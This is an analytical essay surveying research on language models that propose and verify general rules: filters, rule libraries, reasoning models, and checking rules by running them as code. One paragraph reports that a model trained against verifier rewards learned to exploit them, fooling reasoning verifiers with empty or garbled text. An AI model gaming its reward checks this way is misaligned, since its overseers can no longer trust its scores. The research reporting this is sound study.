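The interpretation is better taken as an analogy. Yang and colleagues partly concede this by calling the product "merely a discrimination score". Ellis (2023) built a model that does what the formula describes. It uses a language model to propose hypotheses in English, then reweights them by a prior and a likelihood. With a prior estimated from human data, it could predict people's judgements on learning problems about numbers and sets.

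### What the filters achieved in 2022

Yang and colleagues made two datasets. The larger, DEER, contains 200 rules, each paired with six facts, for a total of 1,200 pairs. Experts wrote the rules on zoology, botany, geology, astronomy, history and physics, and annotators then searched the web for passages from which a reader could infer them. In 40% of cases the passage was already a general statement, so inferring the rule sometimes took little further generalization. Four graduate students checked a sample and found 95.5% of it correct.

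The other dataset, DEERLET, contains 846 rules that GPT-J generated from the same facts, with labels for the four requirements. The lead author, Zonglin Yang, labelled all of them alone before running any of the filters. The researchers trained the filters on 546 of the rules, tuned the cut-offs on 100 and tested the filters on the other 200.

The filters came in two forms, both based on GPT-J. The prompted filters received only instructions and a few examples, while the fine-tuned filters were trained further on the 546 labelled rules. *Precision* is the share of accepted rules that are good, and *recall* is the share of good rules that the filters accept. Without filters, precision was 45% and recall was 100%. Together, the fine-tuned filters raised precision to 70% but cut recall to 54%. The prompted filters raised precision to only 48% and cut recall to 72%.

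We can work out from these percentages how many bad rules got through. Of the 200 test rules, 90 (45%) were good and 110 were bad. The fine-tuned filters accepted 49 (54.4%) of the good rules. Those 49 made up 70% of everything accepted, so the filters accepted 70 rules in total, including 21 bad ones, or 19% of the bad rules. The same calculation shows that the prompted filters accepted 65 good rules and 70 bad ones, or 64% of the bad rules. The table gives the results of this calculation for each filter used alone.

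| Filter | Fine-tuned: good accepted (of 90) | Fine-tuned: bad accepted (of 110) | Precision | Prompted: good accepted (of 90) | Prompted: bad accepted (of 110) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 110 | 45% | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| Consistency | 64 | 43 | 60% | 79 | 93 | 46% |
| Reality | 68 | 45 | 60% | 76 | 92 | 45% |
| Generality | 80 | 70 | 53% | 83 | 88 | 49% |
| Triviality | 88 | 95 | 48% | 88 | 103 | 46% |
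| All four | 49 | 21 | 70% | 65 | 70 | 48% |

The prompted filters were close to useless. The reality filter, for instance, accepted good and bad rules at the same rate, 84%. On each of the four requirements, prompted GPT-J agreed with the human label less often than a program that always answers "yes". Fine-tuning helped most with the two hardest judgements, consistency and reality. It brought accuracy on consistency to 74%, compared with 62.5% for always answering "yes", and on reality to 70.5%, compared with 60%. On generality and triviality, where more than four fifths of the rules already met the requirement, it beat that baseline by 3 to 3.5 points.

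If the four fine-tuned filters had erred independently, 42 good rules and 10 bad ones would have passed, a precision of 81%, based on multiplying the filters' separate acceptance rates. But 21 bad rules passed, twice as many as predicted. Some of the excess comes from overlap in what the filters test, and some probably comes from all four being versions of the same small model.

To obtain 100 good rules without filters, GPT-J would have to write about 222, and a person would have to read the 122 bad ones too. With the fine-tuned filters, GPT-J would have to write about 408, but only 43 bad ones would reach the reader. F1, a common average of precision and recall, went from 0.62 to 0.61 with these filters, but it gives the two equal weight. Precision matters more here because, as Yang and colleagues point out, good rules lost to a filter are easy to replace.

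These figures are all out of date. In the same experiments, the filters didn't help with models smaller than GPT-J. When Yang and colleagues switched to LLaMA-7B, a newer model about the size of GPT-J, the rules it wrote were so sound that its prompted filters rejected hardly any.

Their examination of 100 rules that passed all four fine-tuned filters has aged better. Some of the rules had faults that the filters should have caught, and others had faults that the four requirements don't describe well. "If a land is green, then it probably contains forests" is correct but uninformative. Another rule, proposed from facts about the depth and shape of the Mariana Trench, was that deeper places may contain strange and interesting things. That may be true, but it has little to do with those facts. A third, "if a wire moves, then it might induce voltage in the conductor", holds only in a magnetic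 field.

The word "might" makes the wire rule hard to call false, because moving wires sometimes do induce a voltage. But the rule leaves out the condition that a physics student would need to know. A judge asked only to answer yes or no on whether the rule is true has no reason to supply it.

### Later evidence on language models as judges

Current models are far better than GPT-J at reading comprehension. How well they judge rules depends on what they have to judge, and the evidence is better for some of the four tests than for others.

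The consistency test requires a model to decide whether a case falls under a rule written in words. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested this ability with short stories in which someone may or may not have violated a rule. The models' ratings depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, and tracked human intuitions. Changing the system prompt or the labels on the rating scale shifted the ratings significantly but did not remove that pattern. If a filter uses a fixed cut-off, such a shift can change which rules pass even when the model understands them equally well. In the original set of stories, the models also gave the wording more weight than the researchers had expected.

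Applying a given rule is easier than deciding whether a proposed rule follows from some facts or goes beyond them. Kohli's nine judges had a task closer to the second, and sometimes all nine were wrong at once.

Models do much better when they have a known answer to compare against. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether answers to mathematics problems matched the reference answers. On 1,000 answers, its verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Someone who already has the true rule could use a model in the same way to test whether a candidate means the same thing. That is useful for scoring a proposer on a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who is still looking for the rule.

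The same experiments repeat the contrast between prompted and trained filters. On answers that a conventional program had failed to recognize as correct, prompted models with up to 7 billion parameters had an average precision of 66% to 84% and a recall of 49% to 59%. The best trained verifier, with only 1.5 billion parameters, reached 90% and 86%. (The trained verifiers also received the original question, so training doesn't account for the whole gap.)

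However, when Huang and colleagues used verifiers to reward another model during its training, that model learned to exploit some of the trained verifiers, even though these were more accurate on a fixed test set. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool, even with empty characters or garbled text. Those that give a direct verdict, as the 2022 filters did, were notably harder to fool. GPT-J could not have exploited its filters because it never learned from their verdicts.

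Another worry about the reality test is that the proposer and the judge may share the same beliefs. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2025) had models propose hypotheses for five classification datasets, with and without labelled examples in the prompt. Removing the examples made little difference to how well the hypotheses worked, and sometimes improved them. On such tasks, the models mostly proposed what they already believed. If a similar model then judges whether the rule is realistic, it relies on much the same beliefs, so its approval adds little evidence. The data still helped with choosing among hypotheses in these experiments, which is a reason to have at least one filter that uses the facts.

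There is also no agreed list of requirements. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still treats what makes a good hypothesis as a fundamental open question. The four requirements of 2022 are one answer, but the errors they missed suggest that a rule should also be informative and state all its conditions.

### Confirming one hypothesis with another

*HypoBootstrap*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, takes its method of checking from a different part of the philosophy of science, Clark Glymour's 1980 theory of "bootstrap" confirmation. Norton explains the theory with an example from astronomy. An astronomer observes certain lines in the spectrum of sunlight. Known theory identifies them as light from energized helium, so the sun contains helium. Since the sun is a star, this is an instance of the hypothesis that all stars contain helium, and so confirms it. The observation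 could not confirm the hypothesis without the known theory, which connects the lines to helium.

Glymour's account is unusual because it lets part of the theory under test be used to interpret the evidence. This suits a language model that has to propose several connected hypotheses at once. *HypoBootstrap* has the model propose hypotheses about objects, then about relations between them, and then about functions, moving from trivial patterns to less trivial ones. It then uses Glymour's principles to confirm all three kinds.

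In a puzzle where coloured squares on a grid change position, an object hypothesis might be that each connected patch of one colour is a single thing. A relational hypothesis might be that the red thing is always above the blue one, and a functional hypothesis might be that the red thing falls until it touches the blue one. Nobody can check the functional hypothesis against the raw grid without first deciding what counts as a thing. Given the object hypothesis, each pair of grids either shows the red thing falling this way or doesn't.

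The danger is circularity, since two mistaken hypotheses might support each other. For example, if the object hypothesis wrongly merges two red patches that happen to touch, it will also produce the wrong instances for testing the functional hypothesis. Glymour added conditions to prevent this, but Norton reports that critics of the theory focused on circularity.

*HypoBootstrap* significantly outperformed existing methods at inferring causes, learning concepts, learning grammars and abstract reasoning. This gain is for the whole system, so it could come from better proposals as well as better checking. One clear advantage over the 2022 reality filter is that *HypoBootstrap* accepts hypotheses based on evidence rather than on how plausible they sound.

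### Surprising rules that are true

That advantage matters because a reality filter can only compare a rule with the picture of reality already in the model. Copernicus showed in the 16th century that a moving Earth could account for the observed motions of the sky, and people argued into the 17th about whether the Earth's motion was real or a mathematical fiction. A filter based on the common sense of 1550 would have rejected his rule. If the purpose of proposing rules is to learn something new, such a filter may discard the most valuable candidates.

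We can't tell from the 2022 results how often this happens, because the "reflects reality" label recorded what one well-informed person believed. A true rule that he believed was false would have counted as bad, and rejecting it would have counted as a success for the filter.

A filter that rejects every surprising rule suits someone who wants a reliable set of ordinary rules, but it doesn't help a scientist looking for the few surprising ones that are true. If 5 in 1,000 surprising rules are true, the filter is right 995 times but rejects all five. Norton makes a similar judgement about an apparently successful telepathy experiment. A parapsychologist would explain the result by telepathy, but Norton, as a sceptic, would explain it by an unnoticed error in the procedure.

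Norton's own theory of induction offers a deeper reply. In later work, Norton argues that background facts about the particular subject warrant inductive inferences, and that no universal schema does. On this view, judging an induction requires knowing something about its subject, so a filter that uses such knowledge is doing what any competent judge must do. But Norton adds that the warranting facts must be "truths of the domain". A model's false belief warrants nothing, however confident the model is. So the theory justifies a reality test where the judge's background knowledge is correct, but not at the edge of a field, where that knowledge is most likely to be wrong.

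Yang and colleagues argue that recall is easy to recover by sampling more rules, but this works only when the filter rejects good rules at random. If it rejects 46% of them at random, a good rule that the proposer writes five times has only a 2% chance of being rejected every time. A filter that rejects a rule because it sounds absurd will reject the other four versions too, since they sound equally absurd. Yang and colleagues recognize this problem and leave open whether pursuing precision would filter out whole kinds of rules.

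Their later discussion points to a better answer, which is to check rules against reality wherever possible instead of asking a model. If the task is to find a hidden pattern in numbers or grids, reality is the pattern the designer chose, and running the rule as a program tests it directly. If the rule is about the natural world, the system may need tools to carry out real experiments.

Experiments are expensive, so the judge's opinion still helps decide which rules to test first. If half of the plausible rules are true, finding a true one takes two experiments on average. Among the surprising rules, where five in a thousand are true, it takes about two hundred. A low reality score therefore justifies testing a rule later, but is weak grounds for deleting it.

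## Chain-of-thought reasoning as a source of rules

A model that solves a problem in writing usually states some general rules along the way, even if nobody asks for them. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything written so far becomes input for the next token. *Chain-of-thought* prompting uses this by getting the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, either by showing it worked examples or by telling it to think step by step.

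Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, use two formulas to distinguish direct answering from chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that answers directly draws its answer y from p(y | x, D), where x is the new question and D is the set of examples. With a chain of thought, it first draws a rationale r from p(r | x, D) and then an answer from p(y | r, x, D). The rationale can therefore improve or worsen the answer, depending on its quality.

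Suppose a model is asked how Anthony is related to Alan, given that Alan has a daughter, the daughter has an uncle, and the uncle has a son named Anthony. The model might write that a daughter's uncle is a brother, that a brother's son is a nephew, and that Anthony is therefore Alan's nephew. The first two statements would apply to other families too, so they are candidate rules, which the model proposed without being told to generalize.

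### Building a library from worked answers

*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) turns this by-product into a method called Hypotheses-to-Theories. The method requires training questions with known final answers, but no labeled rules.

In the first stage, the model answers each training question step by step and states each rule as it uses it. The worked examples in the prompt set the wording of the rules, so a simple text search can extract them. A program then compares the model's final answer with the known one. For each rule the model stated, the program updates two counts: how often the rule has appeared, and how often the answer was right when it did. The table shows three invented questions of this kind.

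| Relations on the path | Rules the model states | Its answer | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| daughter, uncle, son | daughter's uncle is brother; brother's son is nephew | nephew | nephew |
| brother, son, sister | brother's son is nephew; nephew's sister is niece | niece | niece |
| brother, son, mother | brother's son is nephew; nephew's mother is sister | sister | sister-in-law |

The rule "brother's son is nephew" has now appeared in three answers, two of them right. Zhu and colleagues define a rule's *coverage* as the number of times it appears in the training answers, here 3, and its *confidence* as the share of those answers that were right, here 2/3. "Nephew's mother is sister" has a coverage of 1 and a confidence of 0. Coverage in this sense includes wrong answers, so it measures how often a rule is likely to be useful rather than how well it fits.

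A rule enters the library if its coverage and confidence each reach a minimum. Zhu and colleagues tried minimum coverages of 1, 2 and 3 and minimum confidences from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the pair that worked best on a separate set of validation questions. The coverage threshold removes rules like "If Alan is a man, then Alan is mortal", which might have perfect confidence but would hardly ever appear again. Wrong rules that appear often have high coverage but low confidence, so the confidence threshold removes them.

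In the second stage, the library goes at the top of the prompt, and new worked examples show the model how to look up a rule instead of inventing one. Even GPT-4 had trouble finding the right rule in a long unsorted list, so Zhu and colleagues grouped similar rules by hand into a hierarchy and had the model write the group and subgroup labels before copying the rule. The model then made several choices among ten or fewer options instead of one choice among hundreds.

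### One prompt for both jobs

Most systems that propose rules use one prompt to generate a rule from the facts and another to apply it. Zhu and colleagues instead use a single prompt to both generate and check rules, an approach they call "induction from deduction". The model deduces an answer by applying general statements to a particular family, but the statements come from the model itself and are tested against the known answer.

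Using one prompt instead of two has practical advantages. Two prompts take twice as much work to write and make the method harder to compare with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Many questions also need several steps, and with two prompts the model would have to generate rules for the later steps before it has worked out which ones are needed. For example, the need for a rule about a brother's son only becomes clear once the model has worked out that Alan's daughter's uncle is Alan's brother.

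The verifier tests a whole worked answer, including whether the model applied each rule correctly, rather than testing each rule on its own. Confidence in a good rule therefore falls when the model later copies a name wrongly.

The method also has two preconditions. First, the rules needed for most questions must fit in the prompt, which meant at most about 500 rules in these experiments. This excludes tasks that a moderate number of rules can't describe, such as judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another. Second, the model must already answer at least about 20% of the training questions correctly. If almost every answer is wrong, almost every rule, good or bad, has a confidence near zero.

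### The credit problem

A wrong answer counts against every rule used in it. Suppose a question needs n rules, one of which is always right, and each of the other n − 1 is independently right with probability r. If a single wrong rule makes the answer wrong, the perfect rule has an expected confidence of only rⁿ⁻¹. When r is 0.8, that is 0.8² = 0.64 for questions with three rules and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for questions with five. A minimum confidence of 0.7 would reject the perfect rule in both cases, and a minimum of 0.5 would reject it for questions with five rules.

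Lowering the threshold works well as long as bad rules rarely lead to right answers. A rule that is always wrong might have a confidence of 0.1 through luck, and any threshold between 0.1 and 0.64 separates it from the perfect rule, given enough uses. Rules that are sometimes right are harder to filter out. Zhu and colleagues point out that a grandmother's daughter can be either a mother or an aunt. Suppose "grandmother's daughter is aunt" is right 60% of the time and appears only in questions that need no other rule. Its confidence is 0.6. A perfect rule that appears only alongside two others, each right 70% of the time, has a confidence of 0.49. No threshold can keep the perfect rule and reject the ambiguous one, because the ambiguous one has the higher confidence.

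When a rule is rarely used, chance has more influence on whether it reaches the minimum confidence. The next table gives the probability that a rule reaches it after 2 or 20 uses, assuming the uses are independent. Expected confidence is 0.64 for the perfect rule and 0.1 for the wrong rule.

| Rule | Uses | Passes a minimum of 0.5 | Passes a minimum of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 | 87% | 41% |
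| Perfect | 20 | 94% | 38% |
| Wrong | 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Wrong | 20 | almost never | almost never |

More uses make both verdicts more reliable when the minimum confidence is 0.5. At a minimum of 0.7, more uses make the perfect rule more likely to be rejected, because its observed confidence settles at 0.64 and it can no longer pass by luck. The credit problem requires the low threshold, which accepts about a fifth of the wrong rules that have appeared only twice. A higher minimum coverage would remove those rules, but also good rules that are rarely needed for the training questions.

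The second precondition follows from the same arithmetic. If the model answers one question in five correctly and each question needs three rules, then each rule is right about 58% of the time, and a perfect rule has a confidence of 0.34. At lower accuracy, good rules are hard to distinguish by confidence from rules that led to correct answers by luck.

Short training questions are the best way to keep a correct rule from getting a low confidence because of errors in the other rules used with it. Zhu and colleagues trained on family questions with two or three relations, which need only one or two rules, and tested on questions with up to ten relations, which need nine. If they had trained on the longest questions, a perfect rule would have had a confidence of only 0.8⁸, or 0.17, when the other eight rules were each right 80% of the time. For addition, they trained on sums of two-digit numbers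 and tested on sums of up to four digits.

The best thresholds for GPT-4 were 0.7 for family relations, 0.5 for sums in base 16 and 0.3 for sums in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 was more accurate in base 16 than in the other two bases, which fits the idea that the threshold should be lower when the other rules used with a rule are less reliable. But this support is weak, because the best thresholds for GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern in arithmetic.

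Running the first stage again with the new library in the prompt might also help. If the partners' accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, the perfect rule's confidence in three-rule questions would rise from 0.64 to 0.90. But any wrong rule accepted in the first round would then appear in many more answers.

Conversely, a wrong rule can get credit for a right answer. The method assumes that the model's answer comes from the rules it states, but Zheng and colleagues found that this often isn't so. On MiniSCAN, a set of artificial-language translation puzzles, six models using a chain of thought answered 16.65% of questions correctly. When the researchers tested the two steps separately, the models both inferred the right pattern and applied it correctly in only 5.32% of cases. Many of the right answers must therefore have come after a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a model can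 also get from the examples to the answer without using the rule it wrote, much as it does when it answers directly. A right answer reached this way still raises the confidence assigned to whatever rule the model wrote.

### What the method achieved with GPT-4

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, with the learned library, and with a library whose conclusions they had randomly replaced.

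| Task | Chain of thought | With learned rules | With randomized rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 50.6% | 64.3% | 9.9% |
| Sums in bases 9, 11 and 16 | 57.4% | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| List functions | 57.4% | 76.1% | not tested |

These figures are for a model that is now several generations old, but they still show where the gain came from. GPT-4 got 99.1% of sums right in base 10, so the unusual bases tested whether it had the right rules. In a manual analysis, wrong rules accounted for 65% of its errors on family relations and 81% in base 16, and most of the improvement came from a drop in such errors. In arithmetic, where a program can list every rule the questions require, the first stage found more than 85% of them.

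With the randomized libraries, accuracy fell far below the level with no library. So GPT-4 was following the rules in the prompt, not just learning from them what a rule looks like. If it had needed only the format, "5 + A = 7" would have helped in base 16 as much as the correct "5 + A = F". A library full of falsely accepted rules would therefore have been much worse than none.

Following a rule was usually easier than finding one. On list functions, where the task is to find the hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another, GPT-3.5 scored 28.1% with a chain of thought, 46.6% with a library of its own rules and 58.0% with a library of GPT-4's rules. On addition in unusual bases, GPT-4's rules did not help GPT-3.5 in the standard set-up, where it scored 24.1% with its own rules and 23.7% with GPT-4's, because it kept reverting to decimal addition. GPT-4's rules raised its accuracy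 from 22.1% to 32.2% when a separate prompt was used to look up the rules. A weak model may therefore need help applying a rule even when the rule is correct.

Of the three tasks, the list functions are the closest to inferring a rule from a few facts. Each function needs only one rule, so the credit problem doesn't arise. The 76.1% is the accuracy on individual lists. The gain was smaller, from 46.0% to 56.2%, when a function counted as correct only if every test list for it was right.

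Zhu and colleagues use one of GPT-4's rules to show how complex its rules could be, but the rule's wording only loosely fits the hidden function. The function keeps only element N + 1, where N is the first element, so [2,5,7,9] should give [7]. GPT-4's rule was to return the element that the first number points to, with "indexing" starting at 1. Taken literally, that gives the second element, 5. The rule seems to have worked because the model that applied it interpreted it as intended, but another reader might not.

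### Reasoning models and hidden game rules

Since then, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, often thousands of tokens, before answering. In that chain, a model can propose a rule, try it on the examples and revise it, which might make its proposals better.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, later published at NeurIPS as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They altered chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack so that each mixed normal rules with invented special ones, such as a chess piece that moves any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models received a record of play and had to state the rules. GPT-4o compared each stated rule with the true one three times, and the majority verdict counted.

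Four of the eight models were ordinary ones (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2), and four were reasoning models (o3, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On the special rules, the reasoning models did consistently worse than the ordinary ones. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, compared with less than 25% for their reasoning counterparts.

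Jin and colleagues sorted the failures of three reasoning models into three types. In a *breakdown error*, the model's reasoning addressed the wrong question, such as whether a chess piece had landed on a prime-numbered square. These errors made up 3% to 14% of failures, depending on the game and the model. In a *solving error*, the question was sensible but the model answered it badly. These accounted for more than 80% of failures in most cases. The most common solving error was needless arithmetic, such as calculating the straight-line distance a piece had travelled, which alone made up 40% to 61% of failures. The others were generalizing from too few moves and inventing rules that the record didn't support. In a *summary error*, the reasoning was sound but the final statement was wrong. These always made up less than 8% of failures.

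They also proposed a mathematical model of how errors build up. Let eₖ be the distance between the model's belief and the truth after k steps. Each step changes it to

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ,

where α is how well the step's question points towards the truth, γ is how far the model moves in response, and εₖ is random noise with variance σ². Jin and colleagues conclude that the expected squared error must be U-shaped: extra steps first help by correcting the initial belief, then hurt because noise accumulates. On this view, every problem has a best length of reasoning.

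The conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. When α and γ stay constant, the expected squared error after N steps is

E(N) = v + (b − v)ρ²ᴺ,

where b is the initial squared error, ρ = 1 − γα, and v = γ²σ²/(1 − ρ²). If α is positive, ρ²ᴺ shrinks steadily towards zero, so the error moves from b towards v and stays there. For instance, with b = 1, γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ² = 0.5, it falls from 1 to 0.485, 0.30 and 0.23, and levels off near 0.20. It never rises again. The proof assumes that the accumulated noise grows without limit, but each step also shrinks the noise left by earlier steps. A U-shape needs something more, such as steps that get worse as the chain gets longer.

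The equation implies that if b is smaller than v, so that the first impression was already better than the level at which the noise settles, every further step makes the belief worse on average. This could happen when a model recognizes a pattern immediately and then rejects it after further reasoning.

### How much the game study shows

The design makes it hard to attribute the gap to reasoning itself, because three of the four reasoning models were small and two of those were compared with much larger related models. The fourth, o3, was full-sized and also did worse than GPT-4o, so size can't be the whole explanation, but it could account for a good part of the gap.

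The scoring is a bigger concern because the judge checked whether a rule matched the designer's, not whether it fitted the record of play or predicted new moves. In chess, a piece might appear only three times. If all three moves ran sideways, "any number of columns and exactly one row" and the designer's "straight, then one square diagonally" would both fit, but the first would be marked wrong. A reasoning model that considers many possibilities may be more likely to settle on a rule that fits the record but differs from the designer's.

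The judge, GPT-4o, could also be wrong. In blackjack, one special rule made a pair of different suits lose automatically. A model proposed that any pair loses, and GPT-4o rejected this for ignoring suits. But in a single pack, two cards of the same rank always have different suits, so the two rules are the same. GPT-4o was also one of the models being tested, so it might have favoured its own phrasing, although this wouldn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 also beat its reasoning counterpart.

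Arithmetic is sometimes relevant in these games. All four special rules of the dice game concern numbers: prime totals, prime dice, alternating odd and even dice, and a pair with a third die that differs by one. A model is therefore right to look for numerical patterns in that game, even if it finds the wrong one.

Finally, Jin and colleagues improved the reasoning models' results while still letting them reason. They gave the models a template for breaking the task down, examples of non-numerical reasoning, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models now did better than the ordinary ones. This suggests that undirected reasoning had lowered their accuracy. But the new prompts mentioned sequences of prime numbers and alternating colours as patterns to consider, and both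 appear in the hidden rules of the poker game, so some of the gain in poker may have come from these hints.

In *The Curse of CoT*, from the same year, Zheng and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers from 16 ordinary models on nine datasets with hidden rules. Direct answers were more accurate by 5.1 percentage points on average. Part of the gap arose because the reasoning put text between the examples and the answer, regardless of the reasoning's quality. When the researchers made models recite Shakespeare's sonnets between reading the examples and answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When they moved the model's own reasoning to before the examples, accuracy rose substantially, though not to the level of direct answering.

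They also tested reasoning models on three of the datasets. DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%), while o1-mini and QwQ-32B scored 18.7% and 13.5%. Overall, the reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens.

These results matter less for proposing rules than they first appear to, because Zheng and colleagues scored answers to new questions. A model that answers directly doesn't state a rule that a verifier could check or a reader could reuse. To get a rule, someone has to have the model write one, even if doing so makes the model's next answer slightly worse.

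### Evidence from 2026

Newer reasoning models do much better when they can gather their own evidence. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tried only triples that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These always fitted the real rule too, which was any increasing sequence, so they never discovered that their guess was too narrow.

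In the new version, a model sees three items, such as two mammals and a bird, and has to find the hidden category, which might be "animal". It has 20 turns to test other sets of three or guess the category. The first examples always come from a narrower category, such as vertebrates, to encourage a rule that is too specific. A model that tests only vertebrates will always get a positive answer, so it has to test something else, such as an insect, to find out whether the category is broader.

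In a test of 12 models on 100 games, the reasoning models generally did best. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the categories and GPT-OSS-120B found 68%, while the best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every non-reasoning model. The use of small models in the 2025 game study therefore looks like a more serious flaw.

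Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute success mainly to testing cases outside the current hypothesis. GPT-5.2-Chat expected only 27% of its tests to fit its hypothesis, compared with 66% to 82% for the ordinary models. The advantage may therefore come from choosing informative tests rather than thinking of better rules. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) distinguishes settings where the model chooses its own tests from "passive" rule learning, where someone else selects the evidence. Most of the systems described so far are passive in this sense.

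The strong models also failed in a characteristic way. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had suggested a rule about spelling, such as that all the words began with the same letter. This resembles the needless arithmetic of the earlier reasoning models, since a long enough search for patterns will find one somewhere. These suggestions may not have caused the losses, because a lost game runs to the full 20 turns, which leaves more time for strange ideas.

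*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) sets a harder task, in which models design experiments to discover the physical laws of different worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed about half of the worlds, substantially more than their predecessors. They also did better with experiments they had designed than with random ones. GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it never considered the right kind of law, a problem that filtering candidates cannot fix.

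When the evidence is fixed, there are fewer results for recent models, and they are more mixed. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could infer rules from labelled pictures of shapes. GPT-5 produced sensible rules for two simple tasks, for example that a picture is positive if it contains any red shape. For a more complex task involving two pairs, it produced the rule that the number of triangles must be even, which had low precision and recall.

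One possible reason is how developers train these models. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* that training for reasoning usually concentrates on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In their tests, which involved estimating quantities such as an athlete's strength from a few match results, Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate than Llama-3-8B, a far smaller and older model. Proposing rules is a different task, but it also requires a model to keep several explanations open when the evidence is sparse.

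A fairer test of reasoning would give one model the same facts with its reasoning switched on and off, have it state a rule each time, and score the rules on held-out examples. Zheng and colleagues came closest. They ran the same models with and without written steps, but compared their answers, not their rules. Until someone runs this test on current models, the practical course is to sample proposals both ways and use the verifier to choose among them, because a poor proposal does little harm if the check is good.

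Checking also helps during reasoning. In the Python experiments described earlier, GPT-5-Thinking did far worse when it couldn't run code before answering.

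## Checking a rule by running it as a program

Translating a rule from words into a program forces a choice between its possible meanings, because a program gives one output for each input. For example, the ambiguous indexing rule that GPT-4 wrote for a list function can be translated into Python as either x[x[0]−1] or x[x[0]]. For [2,5,7,9], the first returns 5 and the second returns 7, so a recorded output of 7 shows that the first is wrong. Someone judging the English sentence could approve it without noticing the ambiguity.

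Checking a rule by running it requires examples with known outputs and a translation of the rule into code. The rule "carnivorous plants probably have trapping structures" comes with neither. To run it, someone would have to compile a table of plants, record whether each one has a trap, and decide how many exceptions "probably" allows.

Even then, the run tests only whether this program gives the recorded outputs for these inputs. The program may not match the written rule it came from, and it may be wrong on new inputs.

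### How Hypothesis Search works

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that proposes rules in English and tests them in Python. Its hardest tests came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which one hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must produce the output for a new input, with every cell correct.

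GPT-4 is first given the example pairs as grids of digits and writes a hypothesis about the rule in English. The prompt includes two other puzzles with human-written hypotheses. The system repeats this 64 times at temperature 1.0.

Testing all 64 hypotheses was too expensive in 2023. Writing eight programs for one hypothesis and repairing them twice could cost up to $1.50, or $96 for all 64. GPT-4 therefore sorted the hypotheses into eight groups and wrote one summary rule for each group, which lowered the maximum to $12.

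For each of the eight rules, GPT-4 writes eight Python programs, and the system runs all 64 on the example pairs. If a program reproduces every example output, the system uses it to answer the new input. If none does, GPT-4 receives a failing program with either its error message or the first example it got wrong, and writes a corrected version. The system can repeat this correction step up to three times. To save money, it repairs only one program from each group of programs with identical outputs.

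If every program still fails, the system uses the one that reproduces the most examples to produce its answer. This makes sense when only the answer matters, but someone who wants the rule should discard that program, since it failed the check and is therefore wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried judging the hypotheses before running them. They had GPT-3, an older model, rank each set of 64 by how probable each hypothesis made the examples. On 21 puzzles for which GPT-4 had proposed a right hypothesis, the top 16 included a right one 10 times, so keeping only those 16 would have discarded the right rule on about half the puzzles. The ranking was probably still better than chance, because if only one of the 64 hypotheses were right, 16 chosen at random would include it a quarter of the time.

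### One puzzle from words to verdict

In one of the puzzles, each input is a black 8×8 grid with a single coloured shape somewhere in it. The table shows the shapes and the recorded outputs, with # for a coloured cell and a dot for a black one.

| Example | Shape in the input | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|
| Teal | `##.`<br>`.#.`<br>`###` | `##.##.`<br>`.#..#.`<br>`######` |
| Red | `.#.`<br>`###`<br>`##.` | `.#..#.`<br>`######`<br>`##.##.` |
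| Blue | `.##`<br>`#..`<br>`.#.` | `.##.##`<br>`#..#..`<br>`.#..#.` |

One of GPT-4's hypotheses was to extract the shape and duplicate it horizontally. The program written from it cuts out the smallest rectangle containing every cell that isn't black and places two copies side by side. In the teal example, the coloured cells lie in rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4, so the program cuts out a 3×3 square. Two copies of that square match the recorded output in all 18 cells. The program also reproduces the red and blue outputs, so it passes.

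A program that put a mirror image next to the shape would fail on the teal example, because the top row of its output would be `##..##` instead of `##.##.`. Running the program reveals the error immediately, though the two rules sound about equally plausible.

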